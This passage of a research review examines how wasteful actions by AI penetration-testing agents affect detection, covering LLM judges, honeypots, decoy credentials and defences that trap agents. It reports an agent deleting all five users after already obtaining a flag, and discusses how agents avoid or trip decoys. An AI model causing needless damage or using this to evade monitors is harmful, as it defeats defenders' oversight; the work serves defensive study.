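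The agents solved the task in 68.4% of 771 runs. In 43.8% of runs they solved it and passed the judges, and in 24.5% they solved it but failed the judges. None of these figures measures noise, because the judges assess each task by its own criterion and most tasks test something else. The paper doesn't report noise results separately.

The paper also doesn't report how well the judges agreed about noise. Across all criteria, they were unanimous in 87.9% of runs, with an agreement coefficient of 0.834, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on noise was probably lower, since Dawson and Wood note that split votes typically concerned actions that could be either legitimate reconnaissance or noise, such as checking a site's addresses one after another at a moderate rate. Evaluators have the same difficulty separating necessary from avoidable exploration, and the judges had no best plan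 to compare the agent with.

Three pairs of runs in the paper suggest that a short run is not always discreet. Each pair has one passing and one failing run on the same task, and in two pairs the passing run was longer (32 steps against 16, and 12 against 8). In the failing 16-step run, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained the flag by changing an administrator's account, then deleted all five users. Dawson and Wood chose these pairs as illustrations, and the judges assessed damage rather than how noticeable the runs were. But the deletions were also wasted actions, since the agent already had the flag.

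Agents that achieve little can look discreet, just as agents that give up early can look efficient. The judges failed 15% of Trinity Large's successful runs and 43% of Kimi K3's. However, Trinity Large succeeded in only 41% of its runs, compared with 92% for Kimi K3, and the tasks differ greatly. On one task, every agent succeeded and passed, while on another the agents succeeded in 70% of runs and never passed. Trinity Large may look more discreet only because more of its successes were on tasks that have a harmless solution.

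The judges' noise ratings don't measure whether a defender would be alerted. The judges read every command and any reasoning the agent wrote down, whereas a defender sees only what reaches the monitored machines, mixed with the activity of ordinary users. The number of alarms an action raises may therefore not match how reckless it looks in the trajectory. Dawson and Wood leave a comparison with endpoint detection software, which watches computers for signs of attack, to future work. They have not yet compared the judges with human experts either, and all three judges were also among the models tested.

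### When a visit is the alarm

A honeypot is a decoy system with no legitimate use, so any contact with it is suspicious. A single visit to a monitored honeypot can be enough to expose an agent, while a fruitless search of an ordinary server might add a few percentage points to the chance of detection.

Even a perfect searcher is likely to set off such an alarm. Suppose a network has one useful machine and d decoys, the attacker can't tell them apart, and any contact with a decoy raises the alarm. The attacker reaches its goal unnoticed only if it tries the useful machine before every decoy, which has a probability of 1/(d + 1). One decoy therefore catches the attacker half the time, and eight catch it 89% of the time. None of this attacker's exploration is avoidable, so an agent can be easy to detect without being wasteful in that sense.

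Xie and colleagues measured how often their agent entered the 8 decoys on their test network. With a $5 budget, it entered 58% of the decoys when it chose targets at random and 63% when it divided the money equally between machines. It also entered 58% when it used the researchers' method, which tries to recognise decoys, although that figure leaves out the decoys the method had rejected beforehand. With a $1 budget, the agent entered 38% under random choice and 33% with the researchers' method.

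In this comparison, the agent lost little money, at most about $0.25 per run on average. But the defenders in the study were passive, and the researchers did not count alarms. An agent that leaves a decoy quickly loses less money, but it has already touched the decoy. The agent had probed even the decoys that the researchers' method rejected, and a monitored decoy could have reported those probes.

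Decoys placed off the attack path can detect an agent only if it leaves that path. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) put decoys beside a real weakness in a small web service. A model with 9.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, found a genuine leaked key and copied the protected records in six requests without touching a decoy. There was only one session with each of two kinds of decoy, so the result doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that an agent that wastes little can miss the decoys altogether.

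Ghifiardi then replaced the leaked key with a fake one and blocked for 15 minutes any client that used it. A model with 4 billion parameters used the fake key in 19 of 20 sessions. The key opened nothing, so in hindsight using it was off-path, but an agent that has just found a key has good reason to try it. The alarm therefore caught a sensible step rather than careless exploration. It prevented no more thefts than ordinary repairs would have, because the model also failed in all 20 sessions in which Ghifiardi had only closed the leak.

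Using a decoy does not prove that a client is an attacker, either. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key fetched the fake one, used it and lost its access.

### Defences that add to the waste

Some defences deliberately give an agent more useless work. This delays the attack and gives the defender more time, and more of the agent's actions, in which to notice it. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) describes several such defences and tests them against systems running on GPT-4o and other models from 2024.

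In one experiment, PentestGPT gained access to a file server with many ordinary folders and one promising folder that contained 250 more, nested one inside another. It followed them to the end in all 20 trials. In another experiment, the researchers planted files that referred to one another in a circle. GPT-4o recognised the loop but still went round it again to check. PentestGPT, running on GPT-4o, began to invent hidden files after three rounds and hidden credentials after eight.

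The researchers lured PentestGPT into listing more than 2,000 files. The listing stayed in the model's input and made every later step 60 times slower. They also added irrelevant tasks to PentestGPT's to-do list. After about 60 additions, PentestGPT chose the right task only about 20% of the time, down from 100%, even though that task was still on the list.

The researchers then planted ten misleading items on each of 11 practice machines. PentestGPT had completed the initial break-in in 14 of 33 attempts without these items, but it never got in with them. Four of the machines had resisted every attempt even without the planted items, so the improvement comes from the other seven. The test measured whether the attack failed, not how many alarms it raised, although the paper notes that a defender could detect an attacker by monitoring some of the planted files.

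The most balanced of the more suspicious agents that Ayzenshteyn and colleagues built still fell for 14% of the planted items and wrongly avoided 25% of the harmless ones. They calculate that it would fall for at least one of ten planted items 78% of the time. This calculation is the detection formula with each qᵢ set to 14%, so it again assumes independence. An agent that recognises one planted item may well recognise others of the same kind, which would lower the 78%.

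Results with newer agents are mixed. *AgentTrap* (2026) describes a web application with a decoy next to the real vulnerable address. Across eight agents, the decoy lowered the rate of successful attacks on the real target only from 95.8% to 79.2%. *AgentSnare*, which adds to its decoys as the agent explores them, worked better. Four attacking models had three attempts at each of 15 applications, and the researchers confirmed no exploit of a real target.

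*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses detection to create waste. The program monitors each client of a web application and marks it as a suspect after a burst of requests for pages that don't exist, which an agent can easily produce by guessing. If the client visits a fake page or uses a fake credential, the program confirms it as an attacker and sends all its new requests to an isolated copy of the application.

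On 40 tasks, this reduced real break-ins by Claude Opus 4.8 from 26 to 5. For ARTEX, an attack system that intruders have used against real organisations, the number fell from 20 to 0, although only 31 of the defended runs were valid. On 20 new tasks, ARTEX's break-ins fell from 15 to 0.

In about half of ARTEX's defended runs, its exploit worked, but only on the copy. The same exploit would have reached the goal if the agent had sent it before the program confirmed the agent as an attacker. An evaluator therefore needs a new map from the moment of confirmation, because no later action can reach the goal, however well chosen.

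### Counting real alerts

None of the studies cited here reports how many alerts a defender's tools raise per agent action, so the values of qᵢ in the examples above are assumptions. Roh and colleagues come closest, recording how many requests and seconds pass before their program confirms an attacker, and which signal confirms it. But the program relies heavily on decoys made for each application, so its results may not carry over to the monitoring tools that most companies use.

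Ghifiardi tested a real alert from OpenCanary, a widely available decoy program. A client logged in to the decoy, and within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login, the protected service refused that client's request to copy records. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. The test shows how quickly an alert can lead to a response, but not how often an agent's actions would raise alerts, because a script carried out the attack in a fixed order.

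To measure how waste affects detection, an evaluator could run agents on a network with ordinary monitoring tools while simulated users produce normal traffic. The evaluator would trace each alert to the action that caused it and calculate separate alert rates for on-path actions, off-path actions and strict repeats. The evaluator would also run the simulated users alone to count the alerts the tools raise without an attack.

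The comparison should include only actions before the defender first responds, because detection can also cause waste. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, three agents lost their access within a minute of receiving the fake key. They then sent 58 more requests, and the service refused them all. Counting those requests would make the detected agents seem more wasteful, even though this waste came after detection.
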